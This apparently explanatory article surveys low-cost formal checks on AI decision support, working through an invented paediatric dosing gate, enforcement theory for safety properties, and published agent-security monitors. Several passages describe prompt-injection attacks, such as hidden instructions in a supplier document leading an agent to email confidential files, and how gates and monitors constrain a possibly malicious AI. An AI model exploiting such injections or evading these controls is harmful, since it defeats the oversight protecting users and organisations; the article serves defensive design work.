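# Cheap formal safety checks for AI decision support on limited hardware and budgets

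## A learned model that proposes and fixed rules that decide

Software that learns from data, called a learned model, now suggests decisions in medicine, lending and industrial control. It computes each suggestion using numerical parameters fitted to past examples, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters what it will suggest for the next patient or borrower. A common precaution is to have a second, much simpler program check each suggestion against written rules before it takes effect. This program allows the suggestion, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Some of the people who build and sell such systems call this arrangement deterministic governance, meaning that a fixed rule layer outside the learned model gives the same result for the same inputs.

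Large firms and hospitals can pay for elaborate checks of this kind. It is less clear whether such checks, with a mathematical proof that they work, are feasible for a clinic with one tablet, a village lender or a cheap control chip. The answer depends heavily on what is to be proved, because checking a model's decisions and proving something about the model itself are separate tasks, and the resources they require differ by many orders of magnitude.

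### A dose at a clinic

A health worker at a clinic might use a tablet to help treat children. The worker enters the child's age, weight and symptoms, and the tablet adds recent doses and known allergies from the clinic's records. A learned model on the tablet then proposes a drug and a dose. Before the tablet shows this proposal as a recommendation, it sends it to the gate, the program that checks one proposed action before it takes effect.

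The gate consists of predicates, yes-or-no conditions such as "dose above the maximum". Write *w* for the child's weight in kilograms, *d* for the proposed dose in milligrams and *D* for the amount the child has had in the past 24 hours. For an invented drug, with numbers that are illustrative and no guide to real dosing, the gate allows the dose only if

$$10w \le d \le 15w \quad\text{and}\quad D + d \le 60w$$

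and the record lists no allergy to the drug. For a child of 12 kg this means a single dose between 120 and 180 mg and no more than 720 mg in any 24 hours.

| Case (child of 12 kg) | What the gate computes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 180 mg proposed, 450 mg already given | 180 lies within 120–180; 450 + 180 = 630, under 720 | allow |
| 240 mg proposed, nothing given yet | 240 exceeds 180 | block |
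| 180 mg proposed, 600 mg already given | 600 + 180 = 780, over 720 | block |
| 180 mg proposed, allergy on record | the drug is on the allergy list | block |
| 180 mg proposed, weight missing from the record | no limit to compare with | escalate |

Nothing in the table depends on how the model arrived at 180 mg, so the clinic could replace the model with a newer one, or with a nurse calculating doses by hand, and keep the same gate. But the gate doesn't propose doses, so when it blocks 240 mg, someone still has to work out what dose the child needs.

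In the third case, unlike the second, the proposed dose is ordinary and only the history makes it dangerous. To catch such a dose, the tablet needs a monitor, a program that follows a sequence of events and reports when the sequence breaks a rule that applies over time. Here the monitor keeps the running total and the gate reads it. AI agents, language models that carry out chains of actions through other software, present the same problem. Koch (2026) points out in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that an agent can look harmless at every step and still reach an unacceptable outcome.

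### Four shortages and three costs

"Low-resource" covers four shortages. The first is computing power, since the device may be an old tablet or a microcontroller, a single-chip computer with perhaps a few dozen kilobytes of memory. The second is connectivity, since a gate that relies on a distant server is useless without a signal. The third is money, and the fourth is specialist staff, both engineers who can write formal rules and doctors who can answer the phone when the gate escalates a case. A site may have some of these shortages and not others. A credit union may have fast laptops and a good connection but nobody who has ever written a formal rule, while a well-funded water utility may want a check on a pump controller that has almost no memory.

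The resources needed to run the gate should also be counted separately from those needed to build and maintain it. Each decision uses some time, energy and memory on the device. Writing the rules and proving the gate correct is done once and takes mostly expert hours. After that, people must update the rules as dosing guidance changes, correct records, and review every escalated case. Suppose, again for illustration, that the tablet makes 40 suggestions a day, the gate escalates one in ten, and each escalated case takes a clinician five minutes. That is 20 minutes of clinical time a day, and the time the device spends on a few multiplications and comparisons is negligible by comparison.

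Computer scientists tend to focus more on running a monitor than on creating one. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) call the effort of generating a monitor typically negligible, because it usually happens only once, and focus on the memory and computing time the monitor uses while running. But they have in mind software that automatically turns a finished rule into a monitor, and a clinic has to get that rule first.

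### What a proof can be about

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, every behaviour of a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system may do. The guarantee is only as good as the specification. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of possible event sequences, from a specification, which is the text that describes that set. They note that a specification written in English may leave it unclear which property it describes.

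For example, the clinic's limit of "no more than 720 mg a day" could apply to any 24 hours or to each calendar day. Under the calendar reading, a child who received 600 mg between 6 p.m. and midnight could receive another 720 mg before 6 p.m. the next day. That total of 1,320 mg in 24 hours is nearly double what the doctor who set the limit presumably intended. A programmer could write a valid proof that a gate is correct under either reading.

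The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is the code, hardware and data that must be correct for it to hold. In the clinic this includes the gate's program, the compiler that translated it for the tablet, the tablet's processor and clock, the table of dose limits, and the child's record. Suppose the worker types 21 kg for a child who weighs 12 kg. The gate then permits up to 315 mg, which is about 26 mg per kilogram of the child's real weight. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the dose per kilogram of *recorded* weight.

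Once the specification and trusted base are in place, one might want to prove three different things, which vendors tend to conflate when they talk about "guarantees."

The easiest thing to prove is that the gate's program gives the verdict the specification requires for every possible input. For the dose rules, with weights in steps of 100 grams up to 60 kg, doses up to 1,000 mg and running totals up to 4,000 mg, one drug gives about 2.4 billion combinations, which an ordinary laptop can test. Testing them all amounts to a proof if the program's verdict depends on nothing else and the expected answers come from an independent reading of the rules.

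It is harder to show that every action passes through the gate, a property security engineers call complete mediation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for authorising high-risk AI actions, assumes that the deployment ensures complete mediation, protects the checking program and excludes other routes to execution, because its own rules cannot establish these things. At the clinic, a worker can innocently bypass the gate by opening the same model in another app and reading a dose there. Decision support also has a gap of its own. Unlike a gate that controls an infusion pump, a gate on a tablet controls only what appears on the screen, so the worker can still give a dose that it has blocked.

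The learned model is the last part left to verify. Neural network verification aims to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a stated region, for instance that the suggested dose stays below 15 mg per kilogram for every weight between 5 and 20 kg. This takes much more work than the other checks, even for small networks. The clinic doesn't need it if it only wants to keep every recommended dose within the written limits, since a proved gate and complete mediation already ensure that. But they don't ensure that a dose within the limits is appropriate. A model that proposed the minimum dose for every child, whatever the illness, would pass the dose-range check every time.

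### Checking while the system runs

The clinic's gate and monitor both check each case as it arises. Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification, which Leucker and Schallhart define as techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property.

Testing happens mostly before release. A developer might run the dosing model on 5,000 old prescriptions and compare the answers, but this cannot guarantee a correct dose for the next child. Proof before deployment aims to cover every possible child. One form of proof, model checking, searches every behaviour permitted by a mathematical description of the system. The number of states to search is often enormous, and the result applies only to the description, which may differ from the software the clinic installs.

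Runtime verification gives a definite answer about the actual case but does not establish a claim about all cases. Bartocci and colleagues describe this trade-off as very precise information about the running system in exchange for limited coverage. Runtime verification also works on a black box because the checker needs only the events it can observe, which is probably the decisive advantage for a clinic that buys a model and never sees its parameters. If the monitor stays in the finished product, checking continues for as long as the product is in use, which Leucker and Schallhart call "testing forever".

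Checking one case takes much less computation than proving that a system always obeys a rule, for a mathematical reason. Both tasks can be expressed with finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of events and accept or reject it. Checking one case means determining whether an automaton accepts one given sequence. For nondeterministic automata, the general kind, this problem is in the class NLOGSPACE, and computers solve such problems in time that grows moderately with their size. Proving that a system always obeys a rule means determining whether every sequence that one automaton accepts is also accepted by another. That problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for it can need exponential time in the worst case. Many practical proofs finish quickly, but the clinic still benefits from the difference because it only has to check individual cases.

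A monitor has only the events so far to go on, so Leucker and Schallhart insist on three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. It should report "true" or "false" only when nothing that happens later could change that verdict. Take the rule "no dose before somebody has asked about allergies". If a dose comes first, the rule is permanently false, and if the question comes first, it is permanently true. A monitor can detect a breach of the 24-hour limit, but it can't confirm that the limit has been met while treatment may continue, so the verdict after a week of correct doses is still "inconclusive". Some other rules cannot be monitored at all.

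Runtime verification in this strict sense only detects violations, so a monitor may correctly report an overdose after the child has already swallowed it. To prevent this, the dosing rules sit in a gate and include the proposed dose in the total before anyone gives it.

### An older idea under a newer name

Practitioners and vendors are the main users of the phrase "deterministic governance". Microsoft (2026) advertised "deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement" in its Agent Governance Toolkit, a free package for controlling AI agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a comparable product in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each request an agent makes to an outside tool and checks it against written policies before allowing or denying access. In the product's documentation, AWS promises "deterministic enforcement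 with strong guarantees". Researchers use similar terms. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in the physical world, places a "runtime governance layer" between an agent's intention and its execution to handle policy checks, human approvals and logs.

The design is about half a century older than the products. Military computer security in the early 1970s produced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks programs' access to data. Its requirements are still in the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the relevant entry, requires a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. A clinic should require nearly the same of its gate, and the small size suits a clinic with little money. None of the catalogue's standard baselines includes the control, not even the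 one for high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose it deliberately.

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it receives. *From Intent to Execution Grant* observes that the concept does not determine which obligations ought to govern an AI system's actions. Determinism does not make the policy correct either. If someone enters 51 in the dose table where the guideline has 15, the gate will approve 612 mg for a 12 kg child, more than three times the intended maximum. The daily-limit check will not catch the first dose, because 612 mg is below the limit of 720 mg. The same error will occur for every 12 kg child on every tablet with that table. Because the error is fixed, it is easy to reproduce, and an inspector can find it by replaying a single case.

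A rule can also be free of typing errors and still fail to serve its purpose. Koch considers a software agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule "Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval" can be turned into a gate without losing meaning, but forcing "Supplier ranking should remain fair" into a precise condition risks replacing a broad requirement with a misleading one. Koch also warns, citing earlier work, that proving a safeguard ran does not prove safety.

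Much of the current effort goes into making rules easier to write. AWS lets customers state a policy in ordinary language and converts it into Cedar, a policy language that, according to AWS, people can read and automated reasoning tools can analyse. The conversion may introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents built on language models, and named specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Cedar is a different language with a narrower job, so its error rate may be far lower, and the review gives most of the field's main claims the lowest grade of certainty. But the gate would enforce a mistranslated dose rule as reliably as a correct one,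 so the clinic needs somebody who knows the drug to read the converted rule before the gate goes live.

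## Which rules can be enforced, and how to write them so they stay checkable

Whether a gate can enforce a rule depends on the rule's logical form, not on whether it is medically right, which a pharmacist can judge. "No more than 720 mg in a day" and "every child gets a follow-up visit" are both sensible clinic rules, but a gate can enforce only the dose limit.

### What refusing an action can achieve

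In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. These mechanisms have a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or could have done instead. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always occurs at a definite step and cannot be undone by anything that follows. A daily dose limit of 720 mg for a child is one example, because once the child has had 800 mg since midnight, nothing later can bring that day's total back under the limit.

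Schneider represents such rules as automata. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and reading a file moves it from the first to the second. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the mechanism stops the program before it can send one. The rule "no more of this drug after a recorded reaction" has the same structure.

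Access control is a safety property because any attempt at a forbidden operation immediately violates it. "Nobody waits forever for access" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, access could still come later. The rule becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time.

Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run of the program doesn't show that. A lender's rule that "the decision must not depend on the applicant's sex" has the same problem, because checking one application doesn't show what the model would have proposed for an otherwise identical applicant of a different sex. The lender can run the model again with that field changed, which goes beyond monitoring. Or it can enforce a cruder rule, such as never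 giving the model that field, though other fields may still reveal the applicant's sex.

Such substitutes are common. A gate that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it causes false blocks by stopping actions the original rule permits. In the extreme case, it permits nothing. Schneider also shows that when several mechanisms check the same program, together they enforce all their rules. A clinic can therefore write its allergy check and its dose check as separate small programs and require both to pass.

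### A payment that may never be confirmed

Schneider's mechanisms halt the whole program, whereas a gate blocks one action and lets the work continue. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Ray adapts the theory to gates for AI agents that take irreversible actions, such as sending payments and emails. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that the actions it allows never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. Because a gate that blocked everything would be sound, Ray also requires gates to be transparent, meaning that they let a compliant sequence of actions through unchanged at every step.

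Ray's first theorem is that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's own automaton can recognise the histories the rule permits. (The theorem excludes rules that no sequence could satisfy.) The second condition is about memory. A gate that stores one flag per child can enforce "no more doses after a reaction", but it cannot enforce a daily total because it can't store the sum. If the gate has enough memory, it is straightforward to build. It runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses any action that would lead to a forbidden state.

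Ray's example of a rule that no such gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Suppose the agent proposes its first payment. The confirmation might arrive a minute later, or it might never arrive. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it must make the same decision. If it allows the payment and no confirmation arrives, the rule is broken and nobody can retrieve the money. If it blocks the payment when a confirmation would have arrived, it has interfered with a sequence that would have complied.

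The same argument applies to every rule that is not a safety property. Such a rule forbids at least one endless sequence even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still be continued in a way that obeys the rule. A transparent gate has to allow each of those beginnings, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described more powerful monitors, which can suppress or insert actions as well as stop the program. An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. This works only if delaying the payment does no harm. It also fails if the confirmation is a receipt from the payee, who won't send one until the money arrives.

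For a small organisation, the cheaper solution is usually to rewrite the rule so that it refers to past events. "No payment without a recorded approval" and "no second payment to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed" are both safety properties. The clinic cannot make a follow-up visit happen by blocking actions, but it can refuse a repeat prescription until someone has recorded the visit.

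Adding a deadline to a rule does not always let a gate enforce it. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, but when the 24 hours run out, there is no proposed action for the gate to refuse, and it cannot stop time from passing. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's theory to overcome several of its limitations, and Ray credits that work with separating actions an enforcer can control from those it can only observe. The passage of time is something it can only observe. A monitor can raise an alarm at the deadline, but a person then has to follow up on the missing confirmation.

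Some gates replace a bad action instead of blocking it. Ray proves that this does not extend the range of enforceable rules, although a replacement that complies with the rules can be less disruptive than a block. The clinic's tablet might cut a proposed 240 mg to the single-dose maximum of 180 mg, but that would still exceed the daily limit for a child who has already had 600 mg. The gate therefore has to check the replacement against every rule. Trimming the dose silently is also medically risky, because a model that proposes 240 mg may have misjudged the case, and the worker would not see this.

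All of this assumes that the yes-or-no facts in a rule are correct. A program can reliably compare an amount with a limit, but deciding whether an email contains private information requires a judge that can make mistakes. For such rules, Ray offers statistical bounds instead. Ray's paper is new, but it builds on the older theory of enforcement, so its first theorem is easier to trust.

### Rules that never block anything

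A gate can enforce a rule perfectly even if the rule is worthless. Suppose someone writes "block if the weight is under 5 kg and over 50 kg" when they meant "or". No child can meet both conditions, so the rule never blocks a dose, and the clinic believes it has a protection it lacks. A tool that analyses rules before release should catch this mistake, although Ray proves that, for a sufficiently rich rule language, no tool can always determine whether a set of rules ever forbids anything.

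The proof turns a computer program into a rule. It uses a Minsky machine, a minimal computer with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding. Computer scientists have long known that no procedure can determine for every such machine whether it will ever halt. Ray constructs a rule whose automaton follows the machine one instruction at a time, and makes "halt" the forbidden state. The rule then forbids something exactly when the machine halts, so a tool that could always determine whether a rule forbids anything could also determine whether any such machine halts, which is impossible. A gate can still enforce a rule like this, because it only has to compute the next step.

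Ray also describes a restricted language for which a tool can always give an answer. Its counters only rise, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. A counter that belongs to one patient or payee changes only when an action names that patient or payee. Separate parts of the rule set cannot refer to each other's memory. The language can still express spending caps per recipient, quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

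The restrictions work because they leave few cases to consider. If a child's limit is 720 mg, the tool can treat all totals above 720 as a single value, "over", because the counter never falls and they all have the same consequences. In whole milligrams, that leaves 722 possible values. The tool can also ignore the number of children at the clinic. Their totals do not affect one another, so if any sequence of doses breaks the limit, some sequence involving just one child also breaks it. Ray's result puts the general problem in PSPACE, so the analysis may still take exponential time, but this is unlikely to matter for a handful of dose limits.

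Rule writers can easily leave the restricted language by accident. For example, "Tablets dispensed must not exceed tablets prescribed" compares two rising counters, whose difference can fall as well as rise. A language that allows such comparisons freely can regain the power of the Minsky machine. Other methods may still be able to analyse a single rule of this type, but Ray's result no longer covers it.

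The clinic's 24-hour limit also causes problems. If it applies to any 24 hours, the total falls as each dose drops out a day after the child received it. Applying the limit to each calendar day is easier to analyse, because each day gets a new counter that starts at zero and never has to fall, but it lets a child receive 1,320 mg within 24 hours.

One solution is to tighten the calendar rule to 360 mg per calendar day. Any 24-hour period overlaps at most two calendar days, so its total stays within 720 mg. But this causes severe false blocks, because a child could have only two 180 mg doses a day where the doctor would allow four. A limit on each fixed six-hour interval is less restrictive. Any 24-hour period overlaps at most five of these intervals, so a limit of 144 mg per interval keeps the total within 720 mg and allows four doses of up to 144 mg a day.

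Alternatively, the monitor can keep the original rule and store a short list of recent doses. Each dose for this child is at least 120 mg, so the list needs only six entries, the most that fit under the limit. If the monitor records times in whole minutes and discards doses after a day, the list has a finite number of states. Ray's impossibility proof then does not apply, and a model checker can in principle analyse the monitor. This is probably the better choice for a real clinic because it enforces what the doctor meant.

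Either version needs a reliable clock. Ray's daily counters rely on a trusted component to label each action with the correct day. If a worker sets the tablet's date forward, the child gets another day's allowance.

### How much a rule language should allow

A gate is easiest to check if the model proposes actions in a structured form, with separate fields for patient, drug and dose. If the model writes "give her the usual amount, maybe a little more", another program must first interpret the sentence, and the guarantee depends on that interpretation.

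*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the rules further. It places a rule module between an AI system and the machine that the system controls, such as a car. The module accepts a fixed number of inputs, each with a limited set of values. The module evaluates the rules with pure functions, which compute an answer from their inputs without storing or changing anything. Rules cannot involve chance or refer to themselves (recursion).

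These restrictions make the module easier to verify. Bounded inputs make the number of cases finite, and a pure function always gives the same verdict for the same case. Without recursion, a check cannot keep calling itself forever. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can then test the module exhaustively with CBMC and KLEE, tools that systematically explore the paths through a program, or prove it correct with other software.

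A pure function cannot keep a running total, so it must take the history as an input, which the monitor provides in the clinic's case. Passing the history in makes the gate easy to test, but it also makes the monitor part of the trusted base.

Wang and colleagues claim that their design withstands even a malicious AI of "infinite intelligence", as long as it has no means of physical attack. The claim depends on their stated assumption that people can write rules that keep the system safe if fully enforced. Their formal proof takes this as a premise, so it covers whether an AI can evade or alter the rules, but not whether the rules are good enough. Their choice of ready-made rule engines is also hard to reconcile with their own restrictions. Their recommendations include Prolog, a language that relies heavily on recursion and in which a badly written rule can run forever.

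Some useful rules do need recursion. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor for language-model agents. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains hidden malicious instructions, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. To block the email, FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced others. Its policy marks untrusted input as tainted, along with any event that depends on a tainted event. The definition is recursive because the chain of events from the document to the email can have any length. A similar definition tracks secrets, and the policy denies any external message that is tainted and carries secrets.

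FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a rule language developed for databases. Basic Datalog can only combine items already in the database, so it can draw only finitely many conclusions and evaluation always ends. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows polynomially with the number of recorded facts. Checking a policy before release is harder, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding contradictions and redundant rules are not always complete for recursive policies. FORGE also lets policy authors call outside functions, including learned classifiers, and a guarantee about the policy's purpose then depends on those functions too.

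The graph is conservative because FORGE assumes that a model's message may depend on everything in the conversation the model received. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, adding a FORGE policy to a defensive prompt reduced the rate of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent, probably partly because of the cautious assumptions about influence.

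A clinic may care more about whether a doctor can read the rules. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for sorting genetic variants, which are differences in DNA that may or may not cause disease. Each variant is a flat record of named values. The system tries the rules in order, and the first one whose condition holds determines the outcome. If none holds, a final default applies. In the paper's demonstration, 21 steps narrowed 5.6 million variants to 55. The system can show which rule determined the result for each variant.

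The language also has meta-predicates, which state what kind of evidence a rule may use. If a rule is declared to use evidence about individual variants, but its condition contains only a score for the whole gene, the software rejects it when it loads. A clinic could use the same idea to require a measured weight in every dose rule. However, the check requires only one value in the rule to match the declaration, so a rule that combined a measured weight with a guess based on the child's age would pass. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this leniency because a stricter check would reject too many legitimate rules. Their language also does not support reasoning about time, so a daily total would have to be calculated beforehand and supplied as a field.

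When the first matching rule decides the outcome, rule order matters. If "allow doses of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram" comes before "block if allergic", the gate allows an ordinary dose for an allergic child. FORGE avoids this problem by letting any denial override any permission, which is the safer convention for a gate.

Converting existing rules into an ordered list can also change their meaning. Bouzinier and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a simplified decision tree based on five yes-or-no conditions, and present the resulting list as the same logic. The two versions agree on 31 of the 32 possible combinations of answers. In the remaining combination, the list includes a rare variant that the tree excludes. This variant disables its gene, fails both further tests for variants of that type, and has a high score on a measure intended for another type. The case may never arise in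 real data, but a program that compares all 32 combinations would find the discrepancy immediately.

### One path to the action

Complete mediation means that every action passes through the gate. This is easiest to establish when there is only one physical route. Wang and colleagues put the AI and the car's controls on separate devices and give only the rule module access to the steering and brakes. Complete mediation is harder to establish in FORGE because a software agent can act through many channels, and the guarantee holds only if programmers have intercepted all the relevant ones. Palumbo and colleagues also require the recorded facts to match what happened. At the clinic, if a nurse gives a dose from the cupboard without entering it, the running total will be too low and the gate may later allow too much.

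A small organisation can often create a single route by controlling passwords. If the gate has the password for the payment system and the agent does not, the agent can use that system only through the gate. FORGE can work similarly for web requests, adding the necessary credential after it allows a request.

The organisation also has to decide whether to block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open) when the gate crashes, takes too long or meets a case its author forgot. In Ray's restricted language, any input that no condition covers leads to the forbidden state, so forgotten cases fail closed. FORGE lets the organisation choose a default for actions that its policy neither allows nor denies.

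A gate can also allow something dangerous because information is missing, even though nothing has crashed. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. The rule "deny if there is no approval" therefore blocks an action when the approval record is lost, but "deny if the message is tainted" allows a message when the record of taint is lost. The clinic's dose gate has the same weakness. It requires that the record list no allergy to the drug, and an empty record passes even if nobody asked the patient. The clinic can fix this by adding a field for whether somebody asked about allergies and escalating the case unless the answer is yes.

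Failing closed is not always safe. Withholding a dose can harm a child, and a car that receives no command keeps rolling. These harms don't arise in Ray's theory, where a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking can never break a safety rule. Failing closed is acceptable for the clinic's tablet if the worker has a printed dosing chart to fall back on. Where stopping is dangerous, the designer has to provide a safe alternative action.

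### Testing every case

With bounded inputs and pure functions, a developer can test every case the gate will ever meet. Suppose the clinic's single-dose check covers six drugs and uses a yes-or-no flag for poor kidney function. Weights from 2.0 to 60.0 kg in steps of 100 g give 581 values, and doses from 5 to 1,000 mg in steps of 5 mg give 200. The number of cases is

$$581 \times 200 \times 6 \times 2 = 1{,}394{,}400$$

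At one microsecond per case, the test takes about 1.4 seconds, so the developer can repeat it after every change to the rules. The test is a proof only if the expected answers come from an independent reading of the rules.

Using whole numbers throughout prevents rounding errors from changing the result for a borderline dose. If *h* is the weight in hundreds of grams, the earlier condition 10*w* ≤ *d* ≤ 15*w* becomes *h* ≤ *d* and 2*d* ≤ 3*h*. A 12 kg child has *h* = 120, which again gives a range of 120 to 180 mg.

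Each additional input multiplies the number of cases by the number of values it can take, and measuring an existing input more finely also multiplies the cases.

| Inputs to the check | Cases | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight to 100 g, dose, drug, kidney flag | 1,394,400 | 1.4 seconds |
| The same, with weight to 1 g | 139,202,400 | 2.3 minutes |
| Weight to 100 g, dose, drug, kidney flag, running total (0–4,000 mg in 5 mg steps) | 1,116,914,400 | 19 minutes |
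| The same, with a kidney measurement of 1,000 levels instead of the flag | 558,457,200,000 | 6.5 days |
| The same again, with weight to 1 g | 55,750,561,200,000 | 1.8 years |

Recording the weight to the gram makes the gate take about a hundred times as long to test without making it safer, because no child's dose depends on a single gram. The gate should round the weight down to a multiple of 100 g before applying the rules, so that any error is towards a lower maximum dose. The developer can test the rounding separately, in 58,001 cases.

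If the finer measurement matters, it may be possible to split the gate into two functions. Suppose the single-dose range depends on weight, dose, drug and the kidney measurement, while the daily limit depends on weight, dose, drug and the running total. The two functions then have 697,200,000 and 558,457,200 cases. Testing both takes about 21 minutes instead of 6.5 days, and the gate enforces both rules by requiring both functions to approve. But if the doctor wants a lower daily limit for children with weak kidneys, a single function needs all the inputs, and the number of cases multiplies again.

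The developer can test the monitor in a similar way. If a 12 kg child has a calendar-day limit of 720 mg and doses come in 5 mg steps, the day's total has 146 possible values, counting 145 from 0 to 720 mg and one for "over". With 200 possible doses, that makes 29,200 updates to test. Testing them all covers a day's history of any length, because every such history is a chain of these updates starting from zero.

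When there are too many cases to test one by one, a developer can sometimes use an SMT solver instead, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The developer uses it to search for an input on which the gate and the specification disagree. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the gate matches the specification on every input. For rules that only add, compare and multiply by fixed numbers, as the dose rules do, solvers often finish quickly even when the number of cases is extremely large.

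## The time and energy of checking one decision

Exhaustive tests and solvers finish before the gate goes live, so a developer can leave them running overnight. Once the clinic is using the gate, the health worker waits for every verdict, and the check runs on the same battery as the model. The wait depends mostly on what the check computes. Comparing a dose with a limit takes far less than a millisecond on almost any processor. Asking a second language model to judge the suggestion takes a second or more, even on graphics cards that few clinics could afford.

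### Comparisons, patterns and policy files

The dose gate performs about a dozen multiplications, additions and comparisons. A tablet's processor can do billions of these a second, so the arithmetic takes a microsecond at most. The surrounding work, such as fetching the child's record, passing the request between programs and recording the verdict, takes most of the time.

Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed several safety components for teams of AI agents. They replaced the language model with a stand-in that answered instantly and ran each component 10,000 times. A call that checked nothing took 12.4 microseconds on average, which is longer than the dose gate's arithmetic should take. A component that read the result of a successful tool call and passed it on took 109 microseconds.

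Another component searched the model's prompt for secrets such as passwords and bank account numbers. It used regular expressions, which describe patterns in text such as "two letters followed by twenty digits". The search took about 240 microseconds on average, and 99 per cent of calls finished within about 400. A component that uses a language model to repair failed tool calls had the highest average, 256 microseconds. The test used a stand-in model that replied at once, so this figure leaves out nearly all the time a real repair would take.

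Pattern matching takes longer on longer texts, and some common regular-expression engines can take exponentially long on text an attacker has designed to slow them down. A gate that reads free text should limit the text's length or use an engine whose running time grows linearly with it. The clinic's dose gate reads numbers and a drug code, so it doesn't have this problem.

A policy engine checks each proposed action against rules kept in a separate file, so the owner can change a rule without changing the program. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes one that sits between an AI agent and the developer's computer. It compares each command or file access with the rules, then allows it, denies it or asks the user. On a Mac with the default rules, a decision took 0.198 milliseconds on average.

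The test behind this average had only 14 cases, and AgentWall gave the expected verdict in 13. In the remaining case, the agent proposed deleting a temporary folder, and AgentWall blocked the command when it should have asked the user. The rules forbade deleting the whole disk, whose path is "/", and AgentWall only checked whether the command began with the forbidden text. Every full path on a Mac begins with "/", so the command for the temporary folder matched too. Interpreting the path properly would have avoided this error and would probably have added only microseconds.

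With so few cases, Aravind's 95th percentile and maximum are the same, 0.745 milliseconds. None of this weakens the main result much, because the checks are much faster than they need to be. If a cheap tablet were fifty times slower than the Mac, the average decision would still take about 10 milliseconds.

For the clinic, the slowest part of a rule-based check is probably saving the running total of doses. If the tablet lost power and restarted with a total of zero, the monitor would allow the child another full day's dose, so it has to write each dose to permanent storage and wait for confirmation. On a cheap memory card this can take several milliseconds, sometimes tens, which may be a hundred times longer than evaluating the rules.

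### Solvers and second opinions

Some checks need more than a list of comparisons. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system to stop AI agents from obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. The system records where each value in a proposed action came from. An account number the user typed is less suspicious than one the agent found in a stranger's email.

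Agent-Sentry first sorts each action into "allow", "block" or "ambiguous". One version does this with 100 small decision trees trained on earlier runs, and the other uses combinations of eleven hand-written tests. A second step clears some of the ambiguous actions using a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. Together, the two steps take less than 10 milliseconds for a whole run of the agent, which contains two actions on average.

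Whatever is still ambiguous goes to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the action fits the user's request. The judge has 35 billion parameters and ran on two professional graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory each. One call took 1.2 seconds. Judging every action would therefore have added 2.4 seconds to an average run, but in the version with trained trees only 3.1 per cent of decisions reached the judge. The average delay from the judge was then

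$$0.031 \times 2 \times 1.2 \approx 0.07 \text{ seconds per run.}$$

Most runs have almost no delay, but a few are delayed by more than a second, so the low average can mislead. The average also depends on the quality of the first step. With the hand-written tests, 31.0 per cent of decisions went to the judge, which by the same calculation adds about 0.74 seconds per run. With the trained version, the share ranged from 1.0 per cent for a banking agent to 15.0 per cent for a shopping agent. Sequeira and colleagues had 5,380 recorded runs to train and test on. A small organisation without such an archive would probably have to start with hand-written tests, and so would need the expensive judge about ten times as often.

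The agent's language model also has to report the source of every value, and the 10 milliseconds do not include the time it takes to generate this extra text. This delay is small on a data-centre machine. On a slow device that produces five or six tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), a 20-token report would take three to four seconds, hundreds of times longer than the check that uses it.

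Designs that rely on language models throughout take longer still. Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with CaMeL, which uses one model to plan the work and another to handle untrusted content. Runs averaged 26.6 seconds with CaMeL and 4.3 seconds with the trained version of Agent-Sentry.

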